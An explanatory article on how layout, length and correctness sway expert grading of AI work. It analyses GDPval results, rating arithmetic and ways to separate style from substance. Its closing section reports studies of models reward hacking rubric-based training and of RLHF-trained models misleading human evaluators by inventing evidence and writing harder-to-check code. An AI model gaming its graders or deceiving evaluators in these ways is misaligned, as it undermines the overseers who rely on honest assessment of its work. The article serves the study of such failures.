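# How Presentation Sways Expert Grading of AI Work: Layout, Length and Correctness

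## How experts grade AI work, and what presentation has to do with it

Expert grading measures how well AI systems do professional work by having people with experience in an occupation judge finished work from that occupation, such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Evaluators use it because most professional work has no answer key. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but a marketing plan or a summary of a lawsuit has many acceptable versions, and only someone with experience writing them can tell a good one from a poor one. Claims that a model "matches professionals" at office work often rest on these judgments.

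A grader who opens a deliverable, the finished piece of work, sees its substance and its presentation together. Substance is whether the facts, calculations, reasoning and advice are right, relevant and complete. Presentation is how the deliverable conveys them, including its layout, visual design, formatting, length and tone. As a rough test, a change affects substance if it alters a figure, claim or recommendation, as deleting a caveat would but changing the typeface would not. Length can involve both, because a longer memo may repeat itself or may cover more of the cases that matter. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about legal work, where attention to edge cases may take more words.

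### How a comparison runs

Many evaluations use a blinded pairwise comparison. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, an OpenAI benchmark. A human professional and an AI system each do the same task, which consists of a request like one a manager or client would send and any files needed to carry it out. The organisers remove the names from both deliverables and give them, with the request and files, to an expert grader who works or has worked in the relevant occupation. The grader reads everything, decides which deliverable is better or that they are tied, and often writes an explanation. The same procedure can compare two AI systems.

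Blind grading removes the label that identifies work as AI-written, but a grader who has read a lot of AI prose may still recognise it from a turn of phrase or a habit of bulleting everything. The grader's liking or dislike for AI work can then affect the verdict.

The organisers then turn the verdicts into a percentage, which they can do in more than one way. Suppose graders compare a model's work with that of human professionals 100 times, and the model wins 35 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 45. Its win rate is 35%, its win-or-tie rate is 55%, and its score is 45% if each tie counts as half a win. All three figures are correct, but a headline of 55% makes the model sound ahead, even though graders preferred the human's work more often.

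A win also shows only that one deliverable beat another. Both may be poor, so a win does not establish that a deliverable is fit for use, meaning that someone could rely on it in the real task without correcting it. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects to bare preferences because they give no reasons tied to stated criteria and no grade that holds when the competitors change.

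The main alternative to direct comparison is a rubric, a list of separate checks that a deliverable passes or fails. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) weights each check by importance, from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical). A rubric leaves a record of why a deliverable scored as it did, and its author can decide in advance how much layout should count towards the score. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of. Yang and colleagues argue that experienced people recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that they would struggle to write down as checks, and that a direct comparison lets those qualities count. A direct comparison can also let a handsome cover page influence the result.

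### A neat report with a wrong total

An invented example shows how a single verdict merges the two qualities. A charity wants a two-page report on last year's spending. Its files show £310,500 for staff, £62,300 for premises and £48,200 for travel, a total of £421,000.

A grader compares two reports and prefers the neater one, even though its total is wrong. That report opens with a short summary, followed by a clean table and a chart, but it gives the total as £412,000, with two digits swapped. The other report, two pages of unbroken text in a default font, gives the right total.

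The comparison counts as one win for the neat report. The grader may have noticed the mistake but thought it minor compared with how unappealing the plain report was to read, or may never have added up the column. The verdict is the same either way, so anyone who later computes a win rate from it can't tell which happened. The effect can also work against AI. If the model wrote the plain report, it lost the comparison despite having the better numbers.

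### From verdicts to scores

When a benchmark compares many models, not every pair meets equally often, and raw win rates depend on who faced whom. Statisticians usually deal with this through the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to work by Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. If a and b are the strengths of competitors A and B, then

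P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in strengths. Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. An analyst estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. Since only differences enter the formula, the zero point is arbitrary, and the analyst has to fix it, for instance by assigning one model a set score.

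Elo ratings, familiar from chess, express the same idea in other units. With a and b now standing for Elo ratings,

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

where the expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a tie. For a gap of 100 points the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64. So a model rated 100 points above another should score about 64% against it, which is a clear advantage and still leaves the weaker model plenty of wins. A gap of 200 points means about 76%.

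This arithmetic doesn't separate presentation from substance. Suppose a model's strength were the sum of the two. A model with 1.0 of substance and 0.2 of presentation would have the same strength, 1.2, as a model with 0.2 of substance and 1.0 of presentation. The formula would give them an even chance against each other and the same chances against every other model. Collecting ten times as many verdicts would make the estimate of 1.2 more precise, but it wouldn't show how much of it came from presentation.

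The model also assumes one consistent order, which graders who weigh several qualities can violate. For example, graders might judge layout, accuracy and completeness, and prefer whichever deliverable is better on two of the three. Suppose model A ranks first in layout, second in accuracy and third in completeness. Model B ranks second, third and first, and model C ranks third, first and second. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. As Fang and colleagues explain, no set of strengths can reproduce a cycle like this. If every pair were compared equally often, the fitted scores would be equal, and the table would not show that each model reliably beats one of the others.

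### Three claims that people run together

The complaint that graders "fall for formatting" can mean that they value presentation, that they value it more than the client (whoever needs the work) would, or that good presentation makes them misjudge the substance. Only the last two are errors, since a client may have good reason to pay for a readable report, and a grader is right to take that into account.

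Suppose that, on a fair reading, the charity's neat report deserves 9 out of 10 for presentation and 6 for substance, because its total is wrong, while the plain report deserves 4 for presentation and 9 for substance. If a grader's overall mark is a weighted average of the two scores, the neat report gets the higher mark whenever the grader puts less than 62.5% of the weight on substance.

| Situation | Client's weight on substance | Grader's weight on substance | Grader's substance mark for the neat report | Neat report, overall | Plain report, overall | Client's own choice |
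|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handout for donors, where a rough total will do | 50% | 50% | 6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | Neat |
| Report to the board; grader cares more about layout than the board does | 75% | 50% | 6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | Plain |
| Report to the board; grader takes the wrong total for right | 75% | 75% | 9 | 9.0 | 7.75 | Plain |

The grader prefers the neat report in every row. With the donor handout, the client agrees, so there is no error. With the board report, the client would have chosen the plain version, and the two graders made their mistakes for different reasons. Telling graders to put three quarters of the weight on accuracy would correct the one who cared too much about layout, but not the one who believed the total, who was already using that weight.

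A weighted average assumes that good layout can make up for a mistake, but for some work it cannot. If the board must file the total with a regulator, a report with the wrong total fails however well it reads. A grader who misses an error also may not have been misled by presentation, since someone who never checks sums would have missed it in the plain version too. Presentation caused the misjudgement only if the same grader, or a similar one, would have caught the error in a worse-looking report.

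### What kinds of evidence can tell them apart

Agreement among graders is limited evidence that they are judging well. To measure agreement, an analyst can code each verdict as 1 for the AI deliverable, 0 for the human one and 0.5 for a tie, then subtract the gap between two graders' codes from 1. Two graders who pick the same winner score 1, and two who pick opposite winners score 0. But graders who all prefer the nicer chart will also agree perfectly. Yang and colleagues make the general point that raters can converge on surface cues only loosely related to quality.

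Graders' stated reasons are more useful. If many graders write that they chose a slide deck for its layout, that is good evidence that they value layout. Their reasons can also show which faults made a model lose comparisons. But stated reasons are weak evidence about misjudgement, because a grader misled by the layout will not report it. The grader in the bottom row of the table would sincerely write that the neat report was accurate and well organised. Formatting can therefore have a large influence even when few graders mention it.

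Statistical control uses graders' verdicts rather than what graders say about themselves. An analyst measures features such as length and the number of headings, adds the differences between the two deliverables to the Bradley-Terry model, and estimates how strong each competitor would look if those features were equal. This works on existing verdicts, often in large numbers, and can show that style and preference are correlated. But style may also be correlated with quality, a problem that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which applies the method to a public chatbot leaderboard. A worked explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better, so adjusting for length may remove credit the answer deserved. The method can also miss features nobody has measured, and it is much harder to measure whether a slide looks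 professional than to count headings. Even a perfect estimate of how much style affects verdicts would not show whether the client wants the same style.

Perturbation experiments give the strongest evidence about what causes graders to score work as they do. The researcher changes one feature of a deliverable, leaves the rest alone, and randomly assigns the versions to graders. Reformatting a charity's report without changing its content shows how much formatting affects the grade. Planting an error in the report, such as swapped digits, shows whether graders notice it. Testing whether presentation hides errors requires combining the two changes, which makes four versions: neat and correct, neat and wrong, plain and correct, and plain and wrong. If 70% of graders find the swapped digits in the plain version and 40% find them in the neat one, the layout is hiding the error. If 40% find them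 in both, graders are missing the error for some other reason.

The main weakness of such experiments is that they may not closely resemble real grading. A planted error may be easier or harder to spot than the errors models actually make. It is also sometimes impossible to change one feature without changing another. For example, an experimenter can cut a memo by half without removing content only if half of it was padding.

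Separate scores are the most practical of these tools because a benchmark can collect them routinely. Graders can give one score for content and another for presentation, or they can compare presentation while a rubric is used to check the facts. Readers can then see where a model won and decide how much weight to give each score. The halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to judgments of unrelated ones, threatens this approach. A grader who likes a chart may also score the analysis higher, and Yang and colleagues note that rubrics are open to the same effect. Checks that leave little to impression offer the best protection. "Does the report give the total as £421,000?" leaves much less to impression than "Is the analysis sound?", but a list of only such specific questions would miss much of what makes a report valuable.

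To find out whether graders value presentation more than clients would, researchers need evidence from outside the grading session. They could ask clients what they would give up for a better-looking document, or track whether clients send the work on as it is, rewrite it, or find a wrong total a month later. Graders and clients have different reasons to be careful. A grader can see the layout in seconds, while checking a column of figures against three source files takes time, and the grader will not have to set next year's budget from the result.

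## GDPval: the preferred model had the best layout, another was more accurate

In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, in which experts compared AI deliverables with those of human professionals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, beating or tying the human in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's researchers wrote that Claude stood out for aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout. They credited their own GPT-5, which scored about nine points lower, with accuracy. The published data support the remark about layout fairly well but barely support the one about accuracy, although the two remarks together suggest that experts chose good-looking work over correct work.

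### How the test worked

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector it picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. People with at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Transformer's news article *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes a task in which the model takes the role of a police firearms trainer and writes a formal report to the chief about buying new duty rifles.

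The 2025 scores come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, which OpenAI made public and calls the gold subset. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that the person who wrote each task also produced the human deliverable. This probably favours the human a little, since a model has to work out what the task's writer meant. The advantage can't be huge, because graders rated 89% of the gold prompts as well specified.

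For each of seven models, Patwardhan and colleagues generated three deliverables per task and had three graders judge each one, giving nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model. Comparisons took over an hour on average, and graders who were new to a task spent 109 minutes on it. That is enough time to read beyond the cover page and open the source files, but the recorded times don't show whether graders checked the figures.

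Two graders of the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Coin tosses would score 50%, so 71% is modest for people who have read everything. Agreement also tends to be higher when one side usually wins. If graders preferred the human's work 90% of the time and voted independently, they would still agree on 82% of comparisons (0.9² + 0.1²). Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models, and this effect would explain some of that. Graders may also have disagreed about priorities. Transformer noted that they might not give the same weight to accuracy, aesthetics and usability.

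The blinding was weak because the organisers removed model names from the filenames but left clues in the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues accept that graders may have worked out where a deliverable came from. This would change the order of the models only if some were easier to recognise than others, or if graders had opinions about particular companies. The organisers could have tested the blinding by asking graders to guess the origin of each deliverable.

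### What the researchers said GPT-5 was good at

GPT-5 beat or tied the human in 38.8% of comparisons, according to a table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), so Claude led by 8.8 percentage points. OpenAI has described GPT-5's compensating strength in several ways. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues called it accuracy, such as following instructions carefully and calculating correctly. In a blog post the same day, OpenAI also called it accuracy, but gave the example of finding knowledge specific to a field. In the final version, for the ICLR 2026 conference, Patwardhan and colleagues dropped the word "accuracy" and wrote that GPT-5 excelled at following instructions, such as producing the requested file format and including every requested section.

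Following instructions and calculating correctly are different skills. A financial report can contain every section the client asked for and still have the wrong total, as the charity's neat report did. The final paper therefore makes a weaker claim about GPT-5 than the first version did, and it no longer supports a contrast between a model whose work looks good and one whose work is correct. Patwardhan and colleagues nevertheless repeat the contrast on their ICLR poster, which again describes GPT-5 as stronger on accuracy, instruction following and calculations.

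### Results by file type

Patwardhan and colleagues also broke down the win rates by the type of file each task required. Claude had the best results on every type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. The researchers took Claude's lead on PDFs, spreadsheets and slide decks as a sign of better visual and aesthetic ability. In the paper's first version, they also described the plain-text results as more a measure of "pure textual intelligence", a phrase they later removed.

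The tasks changed along with the file type, so GPT-5's lead on plain text may not come from the absence of layout. An editor's task may call for plain text and an accountant's for a spreadsheet, and the two need different knowledge. The researchers caution that the occupations and task types behind text deliverables tend to differ from the rest. A lead on spreadsheets may also have little to do with looks, because a good spreadsheet needs working formulas.

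The models also had different tools. The researchers ran Claude through Anthropic's own interface to include its new feature for creating and analysing files. They ran GPT-5 with web search and a code tool, on a system with extra software libraries installed. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude's interface handled files more reliably than Anthropic's programming interface did. At least part of Claude's lead on files may therefore come from the product around the model. A cleaner test would give both models the same tools and have them do each task twice, once as plain text and once as a formatted file. If Claude's advantage appeared only in the formatted versions, formatting would be the likely cause.

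Plain text was also a format in which models did poorly against humans. GPT-5 led there with a win rate that the researchers describe as low. The published breakdown is consistent with two explanations, that models gain from layout when they can use it and that the text tasks were harder for them.

### Why graders rejected the models' work

Graders explained each verdict in writing, and these explanations are the most direct evidence of what they cared about. Patwardhan and colleagues read them, chose three broad categories, and had a model sort every explanation into those categories and narrower ones. The percentages below are shares of all verdicts on a model, including its wins. The two subtotals are sums of the rows above them.

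| Reason for preferring the human's work | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.68% | 2.22% | 3.43% | 3.18% |
| Requested deliverable missing | 1.77% | 1.36% | 7.78% | 6.01% |
| Required content missing | 3.79% | 5.40% | 8.23% | 8.23% |
| Required visuals missing | 2.42% | 2.47% | 3.23% | 3.43% |
| Wrong format | 0.56% | 0.81% | 4.19% | 4.90% |
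| Subtotal, instruction following | 8.54% | 10.04% | 23.43% | 22.57% |
| Unusable files | 0.96% | 0.81% | 1.36% | 0.86% |
| Broken formatting | 2.58% | 5.05% | 4.65% | 8.18% |
| Subtotal, formatting | 3.54% | 5.86% | 6.01% | 9.04% |

Out of 1,980 verdicts per model, Claude lost 51 comparisons because of broken formatting and GPT-5 lost 100. The verdicts aren't independent, since each model received nine per task, but a two-to-one difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

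Graders blamed factual errors for 53 of Claude's losses and 44 of GPT-5's. Chance alone would often produce a gap of nine between counts of that size, so the graders' explanations are only weak evidence that GPT-5 was more accurate.

In the final figures, GPT-5's subtotal for following instructions is slightly worse than Claude's, because graders more often found required content missing. But in the preprint, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 had the fewest instruction-following problems and lost mainly through formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often by failing to follow instructions. The two versions may group the same explanations differently. A missing chart, for instance, could count as a failure to follow instructions or as a formatting fault. Whatever the cause, the conclusion changed between versions, so it is weak evidence of what experts value.

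The categories also don't explain most of the losses. Claude lost 52.4% of its comparisons, but its listed reasons cover only 14.8% of comparisons, so they explain at most 28% of its losses. For GPT-5, they explain at most 30%. In the preprint, the researchers allowed one label per deliverable and left it blank if the grader's reasoning was unclear, so a grader who complained about both a wrong total and an ugly layout would add to only one category's count.

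The same figures roughly indicate how much formatting contributed to Claude's 8.8-point lead. Formatting problems lowered GPT-5's score by 2.3 points more than Claude's, and instruction failures lowered it by 1.5 points more. Factual errors lowered it by about half a point less. Together, these differences explain 3.4 points of the lead. The remaining 5.4 points could come from anything, including layout that graders liked but that never appeared as a reason for a loss.

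### Did experts choose looks over accuracy?

In GDPval, graders preferred Claude's work to a human's more often than they preferred GPT-5's, and they cited broken formatting more often when they rejected GPT-5's work than when they rejected Claude's. These results suggest that attractive layout won comparisons for Claude, but they don't show how many, nor do they show that graders gave up accuracy for layout.

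To show that, researchers would need cases in which a grader chose a good-looking deliverable with an error over a plainer one without it. Each model's headline score comes from comparisons with the human, not with the other model, so Claude could score higher even if no grader preferred its work to a more accurate deliverable from GPT-5.

"Broken formatting" also covers more than looks. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated contained black squares, which a different prompt later removed. A client would be right to complain about a report full of black squares, and so was a grader. This is closer to the donor handout in the earlier charity example, where grader and client agree, than to either version of the board report. A grader who preferred one clean, readable deck to another because of its colour scheme is harder to defend, but the published categories don't separate the two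 complaints.

Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that factual errors are relatively rare across all the models. But their figures count only errors that a grader noticed and gave as the reason for a loss, so the rate would also be low if tidy spreadsheets had hidden wrong numbers. An independent audit that traced every figure in the deliverables to its source would distinguish accurate work from unnoticed mistakes. Without one, GDPval can't show whether the graders were misled.

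At least one person with relevant experience thought the graders had been too generous. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* quotes Adam Karvonen, who knew about manufacturing and found Claude Opus "completely awful" on tasks he provided. GDPval had put Opus at 47% in that sector, close to parity with humans. The gold subset has only 25 manufacturing tasks, so the difference could come from the choice of tasks, or Karvonen might be a tougher judge. His remark is a reason to doubt the 47%, but it isn't evidence that layout inflated the score.

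The evidence better supports the reading that GPT-5 made more visible formatting mistakes and graders reasonably penalised them. Nobody has shown a meaningful difference in accuracy between the two models, so the evidence falls well short of showing that experts chose layout over accuracy.

### Scores since 2025

The models in the original test are now old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. On the ICLR poster, Patwardhan and colleagues report several models above 50%, with the best reaching about 74% wins or ties. That matches the 74.1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. The standard version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored 70.9%, with 49.8% outright wins and 21.1% ties, a result OpenAI attributed to "expert human judges". The research organisation Epoch AI shows the plain win rate by default on its GDPval page.

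OpenAI published a comment from one GDPval judge with the GPT-5.2 results. The judge praised a "surprisingly well designed layout" and then mentioned that one of the two deliverables still had minor errors to correct. This judge saw the errors but thought the work's strengths outweighed them. OpenAI chose this single comment for a product announcement, so it can't show how common that attitude is.

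In April 2026 the scores rose again, and OpenAI's models had overtaken Claude. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9% wins or ties, GPT-5.4 at 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. The announcement doesn't identify the graders, so the December figures are the latest that OpenAI clearly credits to human experts. Because it also doesn't break the scores down by graders' reasons or file type, they don't show whether OpenAI caught up on layout, content or both.

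Another OpenAI result suggests that layout played a part. On a separate set of presentation tasks, human raters preferred GPT-5.4's slides to GPT-5.2's 68% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* attributes this to stronger aesthetics, more visual variety and better use of image generation. Raters may be right to reward those qualities in slide decks, but the result doesn't show whether the newer slides were more accurate.

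OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, as the news site EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026, but it still uses the benchmark in its economic research. In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* linked larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in businesses' use of the company's most capable models. This is weak evidence that the benchmark measures something customers want, but better-looking documents could attract customers as easily as more accurate ones.

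### Layout and accuracy in newer models

Tests that score layout and correctness separately can show whether the split between the two companies persists. Model ML, which sells AI agents for finance work, runs one such test. OpenAI published the results in August 2026 in a customer story, *Model ML completes finance work more efficiently with GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI and Model ML both had an interest in the outcome, because OpenAI was promoting its model and Model ML had tuned its software for that model in on-site sessions with OpenAI staff. The results that favour Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 are therefore easier to believe.

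| Model ML's measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slides: overall visual quality | 77.9% | 79.3% |
| Slides: layout and composition | 75.9% | 78.8% |
| Slides: chart legibility | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Slides: consistent design | 97.8% | 93.3% |
| Slides: following the brief | 78.8% | 77.9% |
| Slides: tasks that produced a deck | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Slides: ready for substantive review | 43.3% | 26.7% |
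| Spreadsheets: key outputs correct | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| Spreadsheets: every key output correct | 50.0% | 60.0% |

Claude was still slightly ahead on layout and on visual quality overall, and GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead on following the brief. These results resemble the 2025 pattern, with much smaller gaps. The spreadsheet results differ from that pattern because Claude, which had the better layout, was at least as accurate. The two models got almost the same share of key figures right, and Claude more often produced a workbook with no errors in the key figures.

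All of these gaps are uncertain. In the spreadsheet test, each of the six models' shares of fully correct workbooks is a multiple of 1/30, so Model ML may have scored 30 workbooks per model. In that case, Claude's ten-point lead amounts to three workbooks. On slides, Claude failed to produce a deck in almost a quarter of cases. If the visual scores cover only finished decks, they compare all the decks GPT-5.6 Sol made with decks from only the tasks Claude completed, which may have been easier.

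Whether a deck gets finished also matters more to a client than a three-point difference in layout. Sol's largest leads were in producing a deck at all and in producing one ready for review. But these results are the most favorable to OpenAI and the most likely to benefit from software tuned to its model.

A month later Model ML published its own report on GPT-6 Astra, and the gap in slides had closed. Astra scored 80.88 for slide creation and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 80.79. On analytical finance, which tests calculation, they scored 93.21 and 92.54. Astra led by 12.36 points on a broader set of financial workflows, but the old division, with Anthropic ahead on looks and OpenAI ahead on correctness, had largely disappeared from this benchmark. Model ML sells a service that sends each task to whichever model suits it best, which gives it less reason to favour one developer than the August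 story did. The August and September results use different scales (Sol's visual quality was 77.9 in August and between 67.25 and 72.25 in September), so scores can safely be compared only within each report.

Model ML scored the models with a rubric and what it calls a visual judge, so its scores show how the models differ but not which deliverables experts would prefer. An adaptation of GDPval by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a hint about overall preference. On that test, GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Sol should score about 56% against Astra. Yet Astra beat Sol on every slide-quality measure that Model ML reported. Both results can be right, since Model ML tested finance slides and Artificial Analysis tested a range of occupations, but at least here the model with the better slides did not get the better overall score. Artificial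 Analysis also observed that Astra took fewer steps per task, 24 against Sol's 45.

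## Improving layout by prompt, and training models for approval

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI noticed that many of GPT-5's failures came from obvious formatting errors, so they wrote one general prompt aimed mainly at preventing them. With that prompt, GPT-5's win rate against human professionals, as judged by human graders, rose by 5 percentage points. This is more direct evidence about layout than the comparison with Claude, because the model and the tasks stayed the same while the formatting improved.

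### What the formatting prompt changed

Most of the prompt concerns how files look. It bans emojis and a type of hyphen that some computers display badly, recommends fonts that work on every platform, and says that most charts should fill at least half the page width. Before submitting, GPT-5 had to turn every page or slide into an image, look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read, fix any problems and check again. One line reads "Every formatting error is a MAJOR ISSUE THAT YOU NEED TO FIX".

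The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and it raised the share of cases in which GPT-5 visually inspected its work from 15% to 97%. Even with these checks, 64% of PowerPoint files still had egregious formatting errors, down from 86%. A single instruction is enough to avoid a troublesome character, but to fix an overcrowded slide, the model has to see what is wrong and rearrange the page.

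### How much of the gain came from layout

The experiment comes close to changing presentation alone, but GPT-5 did each task from scratch instead of reformatting finished files, so the content could change too. Patwardhan and colleagues say the prompt also encouraged GPT-5 to check its work for correctness and avoid excess verbosity. The lightly edited version they published contains little about correctness. It required GPT-5 to match the client's instructions to the parts of the deliverable that addressed them, and to state its confidence that the work was correct, but it included no step for rechecking calculations. Even so, going back over the instructions might lead GPT-5 to add a missing section, which graders would reward whatever the layout.

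Some formatting faults also remove content. If a table runs off the page, for example, the client can't use the figures in its last columns. Part of the 5 points may therefore reflect people being able to read the files properly, rather than the files looking nicer.

In the main test, graders blamed formatting or unusable files for losses in 5.9% of GPT-5's comparisons. If the prompt had fixed all of those faults and turned every such loss into a win, GPT-5 would have gained 5.9 points. The prompt fixed far fewer, at least in slide decks, yet GPT-5 still gained 5 points. Either the prompt also improved the content, or layout had also caused losses for which graders gave another reason or no clear one. A cleaner experiment would repair only the layout of files GPT-5 had already made and send both versions to graders.

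Patwardhan and colleagues changed the software around the model as well as the prompt. They let GPT-5's working environment fetch material from the internet, and they had GPT-5 produce four submissions per task, from which a GPT-5 judge picked the best. This selection could improve accuracy or layout, depending on the judge's criteria, which may differ from the experts'. An automated grader that the researchers built on GPT-5 agreed less well with human experts on work from OpenAI's stronger models.

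### Why training for approval can favour presentation

A prompt affects one piece of work, while training affects everything a model produces. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score covers both presentation and substance, training will tend to improve whichever raises the score more easily, which may not be the one graders care about most.

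Suppose graders put 75% of the weight on substance and 25% on presentation, as the board did in the charity example. Suppose also that a given amount of training buys either one point of presentation or a fifth of a point of substance. The presentation adds 0.25 to the overall mark and the substance adds 0.15, so presentation improves first even though the graders value substance three times as much. If graders notice only 40% of the improvement in substance, training on substance adds just 0.06. In general, presentation is the better buy when

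w_p / c_p > d × w_s / c_s

where w_p and w_s are the weights on presentation and substance, c_p and c_s are the costs of raising each by one point, and d is the share of gains in substance that graders notice.

The advantage shrinks as layout improves, because each further point is harder to gain. Unless layout and substance compete, the argument implies only that substance improves more slowly than graders would want, not that it gets worse.

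*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes a similar argument about training on rubrics, where each check earns a fixed reward however hard it is to pass. Correctly judging how urgently a patient needs care can earn as much as reminding the patient to drink water, even though the reminder is very easy to produce. The researchers present this as an argument about the incentive, not a proof of what training will do. They tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Training on medical rubrics raised its score on a benchmark's case-by-case rubric from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

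Length was more a symptom than the cause of the lost score. The trained model's answers were four times as long as before, but cutting them by 42% didn't recover the loss. Giving credit only when the model met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of it. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that training favors easily earned credit, but gives less support to the narrower claim that this credit comes from presentation. The result also doesn't hold for writing tasks, where the judges preferred the trained model.

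*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal. In its medical test, judges who followed the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. As training went on, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Rewarding coverage can therefore make answers less accurate, although the researchers caution that their analysis is correlational.

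Formatting isn't always an easy way for a model to raise its score. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise or for a particular output structure, and studied how models learned to exploit it during training. On instruction-following tasks, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the format bonus, but more slowly than it did the other biases. On medical tasks it never learned to. When the researchers asked the model directly to produce the format, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the features the other biases rewarded. A rigid structure was hard for a model that small, much as tidy slides were hard for GPT-5. Whether training favours presentation therefore depends on the model and the type of file.

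### Training that persuaded human evaluators

Those three experiments used AI models as judges. The best-known evidence that training for approval can mislead people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which concerns persuasive argument more than layout. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which typically trains a model to get high scores from a second model that imitates human ratings.

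Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. The researchers call these people experts, but unlike GDPval's graders, they weren't judging work from an occupation they had practised.

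The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a general reward based on public chatbot votes or a reward built for this task. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
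| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Evaluators didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In the question task, the trained model got better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Its programs became harder to read, which helped errors get through because students fell back on a few simple tests that the faulty programs passed.

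Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later undercut much of this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not assess whether it was right. For programming, the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that students struggled to read.

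Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the question task with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward without becoming more accurate. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy hardly improved, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The 2024 result therefore seems fragile. However, Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that the evaluators' mistakes were a fluke. They also accept that optimising for human feedback can create incentives to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long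 source.

The numbers in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. Even so, training gives a model little incentive to be correct if whatever scores its answers can't tell right from wrong. The results of Wen and colleagues' control fit this. When they rewarded true correctness, correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less.

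### Rewarding finished documents

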